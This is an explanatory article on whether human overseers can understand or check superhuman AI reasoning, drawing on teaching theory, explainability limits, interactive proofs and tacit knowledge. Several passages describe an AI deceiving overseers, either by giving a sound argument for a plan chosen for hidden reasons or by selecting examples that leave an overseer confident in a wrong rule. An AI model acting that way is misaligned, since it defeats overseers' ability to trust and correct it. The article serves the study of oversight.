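# Limits on passing superhuman AI understanding to human overseers

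## What an overseer needs to receive from an AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people, called overseers, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. As AI systems take on work that few people could do themselves, many proposals for controlling them rely on oversight by explanation, in which the system, or a tool that reads its internal workings, gives an account of the system's reasons and the overseer decides based on that account. This works well enough when the overseer could have followed the same reasoning from a human colleague. It is an open question whether it still works when the account depends on ideas the overseer does not have. People who study teaching, technology transfer and the history of crafts faced versions of this question long before AI.

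Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a real case from physics. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time by bouncing laser beams along four-kilometre arms. After its first detection in 2015, the physicist Rana Adhikari and his team gave design software the components of such a detector and let it combine them freely. The early designs were an unreadable mess. Even after the team found ways to tidy them, the result baffled everyone; Adhikari would have called it ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The design was clearly effective, but the team took months to understand why. The software had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, which probably exploited a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier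 and nobody had tried in an experiment.

Suppose the software had also written a justification saying that sending the light round a further ring would reduce the quantum noise. Adhikari's team would have understood every word, but they lacked the principle that explains why the ring has this effect, so the sentence would have given them an assertion rather than a reason. This is a mild case, because the principle was already in the human literature and a group of specialists had months to look for it. A press release on idw, a German science news service, reports that the researchers published 50 of the best detector designs in a public collection, and that many of the tricks in them remain completely alien to the people who ran the search.

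### Answer, warrant and understanding

Adhikari's team received an answer, warrant and, last, understanding. The answer was the design. The evidence that it would perform gave them warrant, which is a good reason to believe a claim. A person can have warrant without understanding why the claim is true. Understanding is a grasp of why something holds, and people show it by solving new cases, making predictions and spotting errors without help.

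Other work by the physicist Mario Krenn, who created the first version of that software, shows how the three differ. One of his group's programs proposed a way of entangling particles that had never met, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis then confirmed the design, and a team in China built it successfully in December 2024. Those two checks are warrant, and a person could rely on them without ever learning why the arrangement works. An earlier program called MELVIN is a better example of understanding. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes Krenn suspecting a bug in his own code in 2016. He eventually recognised the solution as a much more complex version of a technique from the early 1990s, and his group could then immediately generalise it, which they had not been able to do from the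 printout alone.

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that giving a correct answer, feeling confident, or finding an explanation clear is not enough to show that someone understands. They add that what counts as adequate understanding depends on the recipient and the purpose, so a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own job without knowing the same things.

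So it makes little sense to ask whether overseers must understand AI in general. It depends on the decision.

| Decision | The least an overseer needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Try a suggestion that is cheap and easy to undo | An answer | The trial supplies the check |
| Approve a costly or irreversible action | Warrant | Someone must have reason to expect success beforehand |
| Halt a system | Warrant for doubt | A sign of malfunction is enough, without a diagnosis |
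| Repair a plan or adapt it to new conditions | Understanding of the subject | A check on the old plan does not cover the new one |
| Predict where a system will go wrong | Understanding of the system | Past tests cover past conditions |

European law already mixes these requirements. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. The rule requires more warrant for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, such as certain policing uses. Read literally, the article does not require an overseer to understand why a given output is right. These duties will apply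 to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, after an amendment that the National Law Review describes.

Approving irreversible actions is the hard case in the table. A trial run, where possible, can provide warrant for approval. Without one, the overseer often has to rely on the AI's own explanation for warrant. An overseer who cannot follow that explanation has neither warrant nor understanding, though a fluent account may give the impression of both.

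### Understanding the subject and understanding the system

Krenn wrote MELVIN and knew how it searched, but that knowledge did not help him understand its result. Adhikari's team, by contrast, understood the extra ring without tracing how the software found it. Zhu and colleagues draw this distinction between understanding a model's computation and understanding its results from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued in 2022 that people can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of how the model computes. People still need to know what the model's results mean and have evidence that the results describe the phenomenon.

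A physicist who wants a better detector aims to understand the phenomenon. An overseer may also need to understand why an AI system chose the plan it proposes. The system could give a sound argument for a plan it chose for a different reason, and an overseer who mastered the argument would still not know that reason. This matters most if the system might deceive.

### Three obstacles with different remedies

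An explanation can fail because the overseer has not seen the facts it depends on. This difference in which facts two parties have seen is an information gap. Kenton and colleagues (2024) created one on purpose in some tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where AI systems arguing before a judge could consult an article that the judge could not see. The arguing systems can close the gap by quoting the right passage, which the judge can then reason about as well as they can.

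Disclosure does not help an overseer who lacks a prerequisite concept, meaning one a person needs before a given explanation makes sense. The essay *Strong uncontainability* imagines a 10th-century reader with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. The reader has no reason to expect the device to cool a house until someone explains how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Teaching can supply these concepts, but it takes time, has to follow a certain order and may require practice. Another option is to demonstrate the result. An earlier version of the example, in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, specifies that nobody has switched the machine on. If someone did, the room would get cooler, and even a person who knows no thermodynamics would have decent grounds to believe the machine cools rooms.

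An overseer may also understand all the concepts but have too little time or working memory to apply them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this problem among users of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Splitting the work among reviewers, taking notes, automating routine checks or slowing the system down might help an experienced engineer get through such a log, but a course in computer science will not.

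Missing concepts and missing time are both part of the capability gap, a difference in what two parties can work out or grasp from the same facts. Researchers can easily end up studying an information gap and drawing conclusions about a capability gap, because hiding an article from a judge is much simpler than finding a judge who is less able in the right way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns against relying on hidden information alone, arguing that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in factual knowledge.

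In practice the obstacles overlap. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) gives the example of an engineer explaining a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program combines the votes of many simple models, which is similar to the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions. But the engineer starts with the mathematics of training, and the consultation ends before either of them finds the connection. The explanation fails for lack of time, even though no concept was missing and neither person withheld anything.

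### What the sender cannot say and the receiver cannot take in

In research on organisations, tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Truong and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. They list tacit knowledge among the main barriers to transferring knowledge, along with conflicting incentives, poor communication and a recipient who lacks related knowledge.

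Codification means putting knowledge into a lasting explicit form such as a manual, formula or program. Codified knowledge can be passed on without the person who holds it, but the tacit part may be left out. People have traditionally passed on that part through apprenticeship, in which a learner works beside a skilled person who corrects the learner's mistakes. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on mathematical training, observes that even if every operation ever performed were filmed, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching the films.

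A recipient's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. It depends largely on the related knowledge the recipient already has, as Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued about companies in 1990. The same document can therefore be very useful to one reader and almost useless to another.

Machines, like people, may be unable to articulate their tacit knowledge, although Truong and colleagues assume that machines can. Krenn's programs, for example, produced arrangements of crystals and light paths, but people had to work out the reasons behind them.

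### Human and machine knowledge as overlapping sets

A diagram by the computer scientist Been Kim puts the situation in a form that many later papers reuse. One circle, H, stands for what humans know, and another, M, for what a machine knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, read off three regions:

- M ∩ H, what both know;
- H − M, what only humans know;
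- M − H, what only the machine knows, or machine-only knowledge.

An explanation in familiar terms draws on M ∩ H. Explaining something from M − H means enlarging H, as Schut and colleagues tried to do when they taught four grandmasters chess ideas from the program AlphaZero. They treat a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that can be passed to another agent and help that agent with a task. They describe M − H as containing both new concepts and new connections between old ones. The LIGO ring looks like a new connection.

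The picture oversimplifies in two ways. First, H usually stands for humanity, but any actual overseer knows only a tiny part of what humanity knows, so an idea in H may still be beyond the person who has to sign off. Second, the overlap may be smaller than it looks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that a machine's notion of something as ordinary as sentiment probably differs from the human one in ways that two people's notions would not. Using the same word for both hides this difference, so they propose coining new words for machine concepts.

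M − H, the set of concepts that machines have and humans lack, may include some that humans could never learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates machine concepts that people could learn with effort, translation or a good explanation from "alien concepts", which play a causal part in the model's computation but are fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. Nobody knows whether any alien concepts exist or, if they do, how many there are.

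### Three views of what explanation can do

The optimistic view is that human understanding has no limits that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle is inspired by the physicist David Deutsch and draws on an analogy with computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise explain one another, with notes and tools to make up for limited memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) express a more practical version of this hope.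 They want AI systems to act as teachers that keep track of what each learner knows and pitch every lesson slightly beyond it. They concede that this relies on a cooperative teacher and is less suited to high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models.

Others expect a widening gap to turn explanation into a formality. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot follow, and checks on power that normally work independently begin to fail together because they all depend on the same capacity to oversee. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) responds to a similar worry by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Oversight may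 fail even without a large gap. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) distinguishes the way oversight degrades as the gap grows from the verdicts it cannot certify at any gap, because they depend on distinctions the judge cannot draw.

On a third view, this argument matters less than it seems, because overseers mostly need good reason to rely on an AI's claims. Park wants AI systems to state their decision-critical claims in a formal language, so that independent tools can check them and nobody has to be persuaded by the prose. Truong and colleagues point to track records, noting that people trust calculators because calculators have been right. Rost supports this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can properly accept an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, as long as they can judge its results for themselves.

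That proviso is the weak point, since a superhuman system may act in areas where people can't tell good results from bad until much later. Formal checking has a related weakness, which Park acknowledges. A valid proof can rest on false premises or address a badly specified question. Somebody has to choose what to check, and choosing well takes some understanding of what could go wrong. The optimist thinks people can acquire that understanding as systems improve, while a defender of warrant has to hope that they need only a little of it.

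## Formal arguments about what a limited learner can be taught or can check

### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch, whose ideas underlie the optimistic view, holds that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies that if the brain's capacity means speed and memory, people can extend it with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper (quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*).

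The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In 1989 he defined a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks that some ordinary natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, and that human minds can never form a concept of that property.

Deutsch's argument depends on its "if", because paper helps someone who runs out of memory but not someone who cannot form the idea to write on it. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, and so could have carried out any computation. But he would not have known why he was doing any of it, and he could not have worked out a step again if he had forgotten it. Judged by whether he could solve new cases and spot errors,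 he would have known the procedure without understanding it.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't limit how long understanding takes, and overseers have limited time. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models a learner as a set of starting concepts plus rules for which concepts unlock which others. A learner who lacks the prerequisites for an explanation gains no more from it than from noise. Each lesson adds at most one concept. In the paper's running example, a child who can count must learn addition, then how to arrange objects in rows and columns, then multiplication. The child needs at least three lessons to reach multiplication, however good the teacher is, and three are enough if the teacher follows the right order.

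Because of this all-or-nothing jump, dividing teaching time equally among overseers can leave none of them understanding an idea. Suppose two overseers each need three more lessons to understand it, but there is time for only four lessons before a decision. If each gets two, neither will understand the idea, but if one gets three, that person will. A joint lecture may do even worse, because people with different backgrounds can need the same concepts in a different order. Taşkesen finds that a common curriculum can be slower than individual teaching by a factor proportional to the number of kinds of learner. An AI tutor that tracks each learner would avoid this slowdown, but it could not shorten the chain of prerequisites.

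Real learning is less abrupt than this. The model leaves out analogy and forgetting, and its learner loses any explanation that arrives too early, whereas a real student can write down a formula and return to it later, as Taşkesen acknowledges. The deadline problem would remain even if the model were corrected, because universality is a claim about what people could eventually understand. An overseer who needs three more years of study to understand an idea can't use it today.

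The difficulty for McGinn's side is finding an example. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) lists the cases he proposes: the relation of mind to body, the nature of the self, and free will. All three are unsolved, but people may yet solve them. The paper also distinguishes being unable to grasp an answer intuitively from being unable to reach it at all. Physicists, for example, work successfully with quantum theory, though few of them find it intuitive.

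Taşkesen gives a more convincing example, a person blind from birth who wants to know what purple looks like. This person can learn the wavelengths, where purple sits between red and blue, and which objects sighted people call purple, but no sequence of lessons is guaranteed to produce the experience. But this is a limit on one person's access to a sensation, whereas McGinn claimed that a whole species cannot grasp a theory. No one has confirmed a case of this. Confirming one would be hard even if an AI understood the theory and failed to teach it, because the failure might be due to bad teaching or too little time.

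For oversight, the two positions are closer than they look. Taşkesen treats a learner's basic architecture as fixed for the length of a teaching interaction, so abstract algebra counts as unteachable to a toddler, even one who may master it twenty years later. Similarly, an overseer who must decide this week cannot learn many ideas in time, even though no philosopher would call those ideas closed to human minds.

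### Teaching by example

Computer scientists have a precise way to measure how much a helpful teacher must show. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a learner who has a set of possible rules in mind, each of which answers yes or no for every item in some collection. The teacher knows the correct rule and shows items with their correct answers. A teaching sequence is a list of such labelled examples that only the correct rule fits. The teaching dimension of the set of rules is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

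TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

Goldman and Kearns require the sequence to work for any learner who keeps only rules that fit the examples. This prevents the teacher and learner from cheating with a prearranged code, such as one in which the choice of item identifies the rule.

A threshold rule on 1,000 ordered points labels every point before some cut-off "no" and every point from there on "yes". There are 1,001 such rules, including the two that give every point the same label. If the cut-off is at point 638, a teacher can rule out every other threshold rule by showing that 637 is a no and 638 is a yes. Two examples are enough wherever the cut-off lies, so the teaching dimension is 2. A learner who chose which points to ask about would need about ten questions, halving the range each time. A learner who saw points at random would need about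 1,500 draws on average to see both 637 and 638. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same kind of threshold to show how far a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

Suppose a learner who can conceive of only two rules, "always yes" and "always no", sees the same two examples. Neither rule fits both examples. The learner can do no better than "always no", which is right for 637 of the 1,000 points. No number of further examples, new or repeated, would bring the learner closer to the idea of a cut-off.

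The contradiction gives this learner evidence that the true rule is not among those it is considering. That is reason for doubt, and in some cases reason enough to halt a system. But the learner gets this evidence only if the examples come from both sides of the cut-off. If the teacher shows only points from 638 upwards, "always yes" fits perfectly and the learner has no sign that anything is missing. An AI system that picked its own examples could therefore leave an overseer confident in a wrong rule without saying anything false.

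Goldman and Kearns also describe a set of rules that is simple to state but very hard to teach. One rule accepts every item, and each of the others accepts all but one. With 1,000 items, a teacher can convey any rule that has an exception by showing that exception, but must show all 1,000 items to convey the rule without exceptions, because each example rules out only one possible exception. The claim that an AI system behaves acceptably on every input has the same form as the rule without exceptions. One counterexample refutes it, but an overseer who has only examples cannot establish it without checking every input.

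Goldman and Kearns prove that removing the single troublesome rule lowers the teaching dimension of the rest to 1. To get round the problem, they suggest teaching a nearby easy rule and then listing where the true one differs. A teacher could convey "yes except for item 400" with one example and then correct item 400. This takes far fewer examples, but the learner has to accept statements about how two rules differ as well as labelled examples. Human explanation depends heavily on such statements. They work only if the learner can form the rules they refer to, and someone would first have to teach the learner with two constant rules what a cut-off is.

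### The cost of different expectations

Two people may have all the same concepts and still misunderstand each other because they expect different things. A physician and an engineer who hear "the line is down" think of different lines. *Compression without a Common Prior* (Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan, 2011) analyzes the effect of this mismatch on communication. In its model, a sender and a receiver each have a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible meanings of a message. The two priors are α-close if the probabilities they give each meaning differ by at most a factor of α.

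Sender and receiver share a dictionary that lists the possible meanings of every expression, and the receiver picks the listed meaning that seems most likely. The sender therefore looks for the shortest expression whose intended meaning the sender considers more than α² times as likely as any other listed meaning. The factor is squared so that the receiver still picks the intended meaning, even if the receiver rates it α times lower than the sender does and rates a rival meaning α times higher.

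If the sender and receiver have identical priors, messages can average about H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of the sender's prior, a measure of how unpredictable the messages are. Juba and colleagues show that if the priors differ by a factor of up to α, their scheme needs an average of at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits. A factor of a million adds about 42 bits, or roughly five typed characters. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, prove that in the worst case no error-free scheme can do much better. The extra length falls to about 28 bits if the parties accept one misunderstanding in a hundred, and to about 20 if the receiver can tell the sender when to stop.

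So a large difference in expectations takes little extra communication to overcome, and a short conversation takes less than a long careful statement. But the result depends on the shared dictionary. A meaning the receiver has never thought of has probability zero in the receiver's prior, so no finite α covers it and the formula gives no bound. The result applies to two parties who weigh the same ideas differently, but it does not cover a receiver who lacks a prerequisite concept.

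An overseer can also learn what an AI system claims much more easily than they can come to share its assessment. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies a person and a robot who exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity, such as how good an outcome would be, nearly match. Earlier work by Scott Aaronson shows that if they start with the same prior, the number of messages need not depend on how many situations the task can involve. Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, which is about 1.1 trillion for a task described by 40 yes-or-no facts. The bound is an upper limit, so a task with helpful structure may need far fewer messages. But it suggests why an overseer can quickly learn that an AI system rates a plan as safe and still need many more messages to reach the same rating.

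### Explanations shorter than the system

An overseer who wants to understand the system itself cannot get an explanation that is both simpler than the system and accurate on every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler rule that imitates the AI system, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour. An explanation that matched the system on every input would itself be a program for the system, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such program.

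That theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because a single unimportant disagreement satisfies it. Rao also shows that explanations of a limited region can be far simpler than explanations of the whole. In the row of 1,000 points, "always yes" is correct for every point from 638 upwards. The learner who could never grasp a threshold can safely use that rule there if somebody else says where the region begins. Rao leaves open how much complexity a human reader can handle. Experimenters who test machine-written rules on people call the usable range of complexity the cognitive window.

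Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, a system that performs well in it, an explanation short enough to read, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a fixed program could use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. Leaving out small terms and a constant, their inequality is

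average surprise + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

with everything in bits. Surprise is low when the system gives high probability to the correct output, so it measures performance. The reasoning is about compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation could use the system's probabilities to write each correct output in a short code, whose length is the surprise. The explanation and the code together then describe the output, and no description can be shorter than the shortest one possible.

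Suppose correct outputs take a million bits each to describe, given the input, and a good system leaves 300,000 bits of surprise. An explanation of the system's behaviour on a single input must then average about 700,000 bits, or 100,000 typed characters, which is about fifty pages. These figures are invented, and nobody can compute the real ones because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that real environments are complex enough for the result to matter in practice, though they think it is supported by the fact that small programs have long failed to produce good text.

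Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. Suzuki and Wang sensibly advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. But few overseers need an explanation complete enough to reconstruct every output probability. They need the parts that bear on the decision, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining exactly those. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations for future work, so the theorem doesn't settle how good a partial explanation can be. An overseer given a partial explanation still depends on whoever selects the parts, and a selection can do a lot of harm, as the example of the learner who saw only points above 638 shows.

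### Checking a claim without understanding it

A person who wants to know only whether a claim is true can often avoid these demands. In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff changed what computer scientists count as a proof. A classical proof is a text that a reader checks line by line. In an interactive proof, as lecture notes from MIT describe it, the person checking the claim (the verifier) holds a conversation with the party making it (the prover). The verifier may also make random choices and accept a tiny chance of error.

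The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a very long sum with very little work. For example, suppose the sum is of the values of p(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy with x and y each set to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the total is 9. The parties do all arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100, but this doesn't change any of the values here.

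The prover states the total, then sends a formula in x alone, which should be the sum over y. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total, picks a random x between 0 and 100, and evaluates the formula there. The result becomes the new total to check, with x fixed. When no variables remain, the verifier computes p once at the random point and compares it with the latest total. The table shows the steps for an honest prover and for one that claims the total is 10.

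| Step | Honest prover, total 9 | False claim, total 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a formula in x | 7x + 1 | 8x + 1 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 8 = 9, passes | 1 + 9 = 10, passes |
| Verifier picks x = 5; new total | 36 | 41 |
| Prover sends a formula in y | 16y + 10 | 21y + 10 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 26 = 36, passes | 10 + 31 = 41, passes |
| Verifier picks y = 4; final value | 74 | 94 |
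| Verifier computes p(5, 4) = 74 | Accepts | Rejects |

A prover who claims a false total must send a false first formula, since the true one would fail the check. The false formula 8x + 1 agrees with the true 7x + 1 only at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has a new false total to defend, and so on until the verifier computes the last value without help. In this small example, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2 in 101.

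The savings appear at scale. With 20 variables the sum has 2²⁰ terms, just over a million. Let each variable appear with a power of at most 3, and let the arithmetic use a field (a number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) of about 2⁶¹ elements. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover states the total and sends a cubic formula in the first variable, which takes four numbers.
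2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the total, picks a random element of the field, and computes the new total.
3. They repeat this for each of the other 19 variables.
4. The verifier computes the original formula once, at the 20 random values, and accepts if the result matches the last total.

Over the 20 rounds, the prover sends 80 numbers, which fit in about 640 bytes. *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) explains that the verifier evaluates the original formula once, whereas adding directly would require evaluating it at every combination of inputs, here more than a million. Two different cubics can agree at no more than three points, so a false claim has at most a 3 in 2⁶¹ chance of going undetected in each round. In *ZK Proofs*, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz gives the general bound as the sum of the powers divided by the size of the field, which here is 60/2⁶¹, or about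 one chance in 38 quadrillion.

This bound holds however clever the prover is, as long as it can't predict the verifier's random choices. Few other results in this area hold regardless of the capability gap. But the verifier learns only that the total is correct. If one coefficient of the formula changed, the verifier could not tell how the total would change and would have to run the protocol again.

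Zero-knowledge proofs are the extreme case of this separation, because the verifier becomes convinced that a statement is true and learns nothing else. A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and one is green. A colour-blind man holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. His friend then says whether he swapped them. Someone who was guessing would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so after 20 correct answers the man has excellent reason to believe that his friend can tell the balls apart. He still doesn't know which ball is red, because his friend told him only whether he had swapped them, which he already knew.

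Much like Taşkesen's blind learner, the man lacks the visual concept on which the difference depends, but he still has warrant to believe that his friend can tell the balls apart. He doesn't have warrant to believe that they differ in colour, because the game would go the same way if they were the same colour and one had a scratch too fine for him to notice.

Sum-check alone is not zero-knowledge, because the formulas the prover sends reveal partial sums. ZKProof (2020) describes how researchers combine it with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, to hide these sums and make the proofs much shorter. The resulting proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, which is a reasonable assumption about an ordinary company's server but less so about a superhuman AI system.

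### What the verifier must be able to state

These protocols need a claim that the verifier can state exactly, such as "This sum is 9", and rules for checking it that require no judgement. They can't be applied to a claim like "This plan will not harm anyone" until somebody has specified what counts as harm and how to compute it.

Standard protocols for verifying computations check exact arithmetic, but AI systems usually calculate with rounded numbers. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues developed a version that proves a sum is approximately right, with a tolerance that the verifier sets. A false claim is less likely to pass the larger its error is relative to that tolerance. This could help people confirm that a company ran the model it says it ran, although the protocol still checks only a claim about a number.

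Some proposals for overseeing AI, including debate between AI systems, borrow from a theorem called IP = PSPACE. It shows that a verifier with modest resources can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation would take. Nayebi points out that the theorem fails when the problem includes a human judgement that the protocol can only consult as a black box. In the small example, the verifier caught the false claim by computing p at x = 5 and y = 4, although the sum involved only zeros and ones. It could do this because a formula also has values at other numbers. A person can say whether a plan with or without a certain feature is acceptable, but can't judge a plan with five of a feature that is either present or absent.

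*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) objects more broadly that many important tasks are hard to formalise. It also argues that AI-written formal proofs do not remove the problem, since people would have to trust the AI whenever a proof was too long for them to read. This second argument is weaker, because a small, well-tested program, such as the checker in the proof language Lean, can check a proof that no person reads. People then have to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem. The first objection still holds, because a checker cannot verify a claim that nobody has formalised.

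*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that even when a policy is stated formally, any fixed verifier will fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases of AI behaviour that comply with it. Such a verifier may never approve anything unsafe, but it will leave some safe behaviour unapproved. The result concerns a single verifier working unaided. It does not rule out having an AI system supply a certificate with each action for a simple program to check, even if finding that certificate takes superhuman ability.

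## Case studies of skills that written instructions did not carry

A proof checker can only check a claim that someone has stated exactly, and much of what skilled people know has never been stated that way. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts with the example of cycling. A person can ride well without being able to say how they keep their balance, or even while believing a completely wrong theory of it. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi summarizes this as "we can know more than we can tell".

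Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses. People can usually describe what they attend to, but they know what they rely on only through what it contributes to the whole, and attending to it directly spoils the performance. Polanyi finds the same pattern in recognition. A medical student can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until the student has applied them to patients.

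Polanyi accepts that researchers may find out how a cyclist balances by studying the cyclist's movements, but he argues that the cyclist knew how to balance before anyone found out. He also cites experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Once someone had identified the right syllables, they were easy to notice. So an outside observer can sometimes put into words what the person with the knowledge cannot.

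Polanyi argues that teaching succeeds only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and that through this effort the pupil discovers something the teacher did not manage to say.

### Which tacit knowledge could someone write down?

Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists pass on skills. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

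People could write down all relational tacit knowledge, at least a bit at a time. It stays tacit because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the listener needs to hear.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks it can be explained in principle, but the explanation may not help someone who needs the skill. A rider on Earth falls over before they can apply a written rule for balancing, but Collins says a bicycle would topple more slowly on the Moon, where a rider might have time to use the rule. Whether written instructions help therefore depends on how quickly the reader can apply them, as well as on the quality of the text.

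Collective tacit knowledge is a grasp of what a community counts as right. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but in Collins's view it cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting an opponent with a baseball bat, but everyone in the sport would know that this was not a proper move. Collins sees no way of writing such knowledge down "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may find one. Turner (2013) disputes the category in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, arguing that the evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, which doesn't require any knowledge that belongs to the group.

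In human oversight of AI, people mostly hold the collective kind of tacit knowledge, and the AI system needs it, for example to judge what counts as harm. The relational and somatic kinds matter more when knowledge passes from the AI to people. The three kinds are hard to tell apart in practice because they usually occur together, and with each one a learner finds that reading doesn't help but spending time with someone who has the skill does.

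### Seven British laboratories and a new laser

Collins's first case was the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. A gas laser needs an electrical discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump across in a single arc. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work much above half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced one that ran at full atmospheric pressure. It used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the discharge across the beam instead of along it.

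Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. Two were government laboratories, which he called "Grimbledon" (a defence laboratory) and "Whitehall", and five were university physics departments, which he called "Seawich", "Baird", A, B and C. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. The laser suited his purpose because it gave a clear test of whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge. It also cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

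Most of the British groups heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and a fuller article appeared in *Applied Physics Letters* that June. Preprints and internal reports also circulated, and about thirteen papers a quarter were soon citing the original article. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded.

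The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved a long stay, such as a fellowship or student placement. Grimbledon was the main British source, Seawich helped others gain access to it, and Baird, the only Scottish university in the set, learned from scientists in America. One visit was often not enough, and groups that still failed after a visit went back or telephoned. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Collins was told of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

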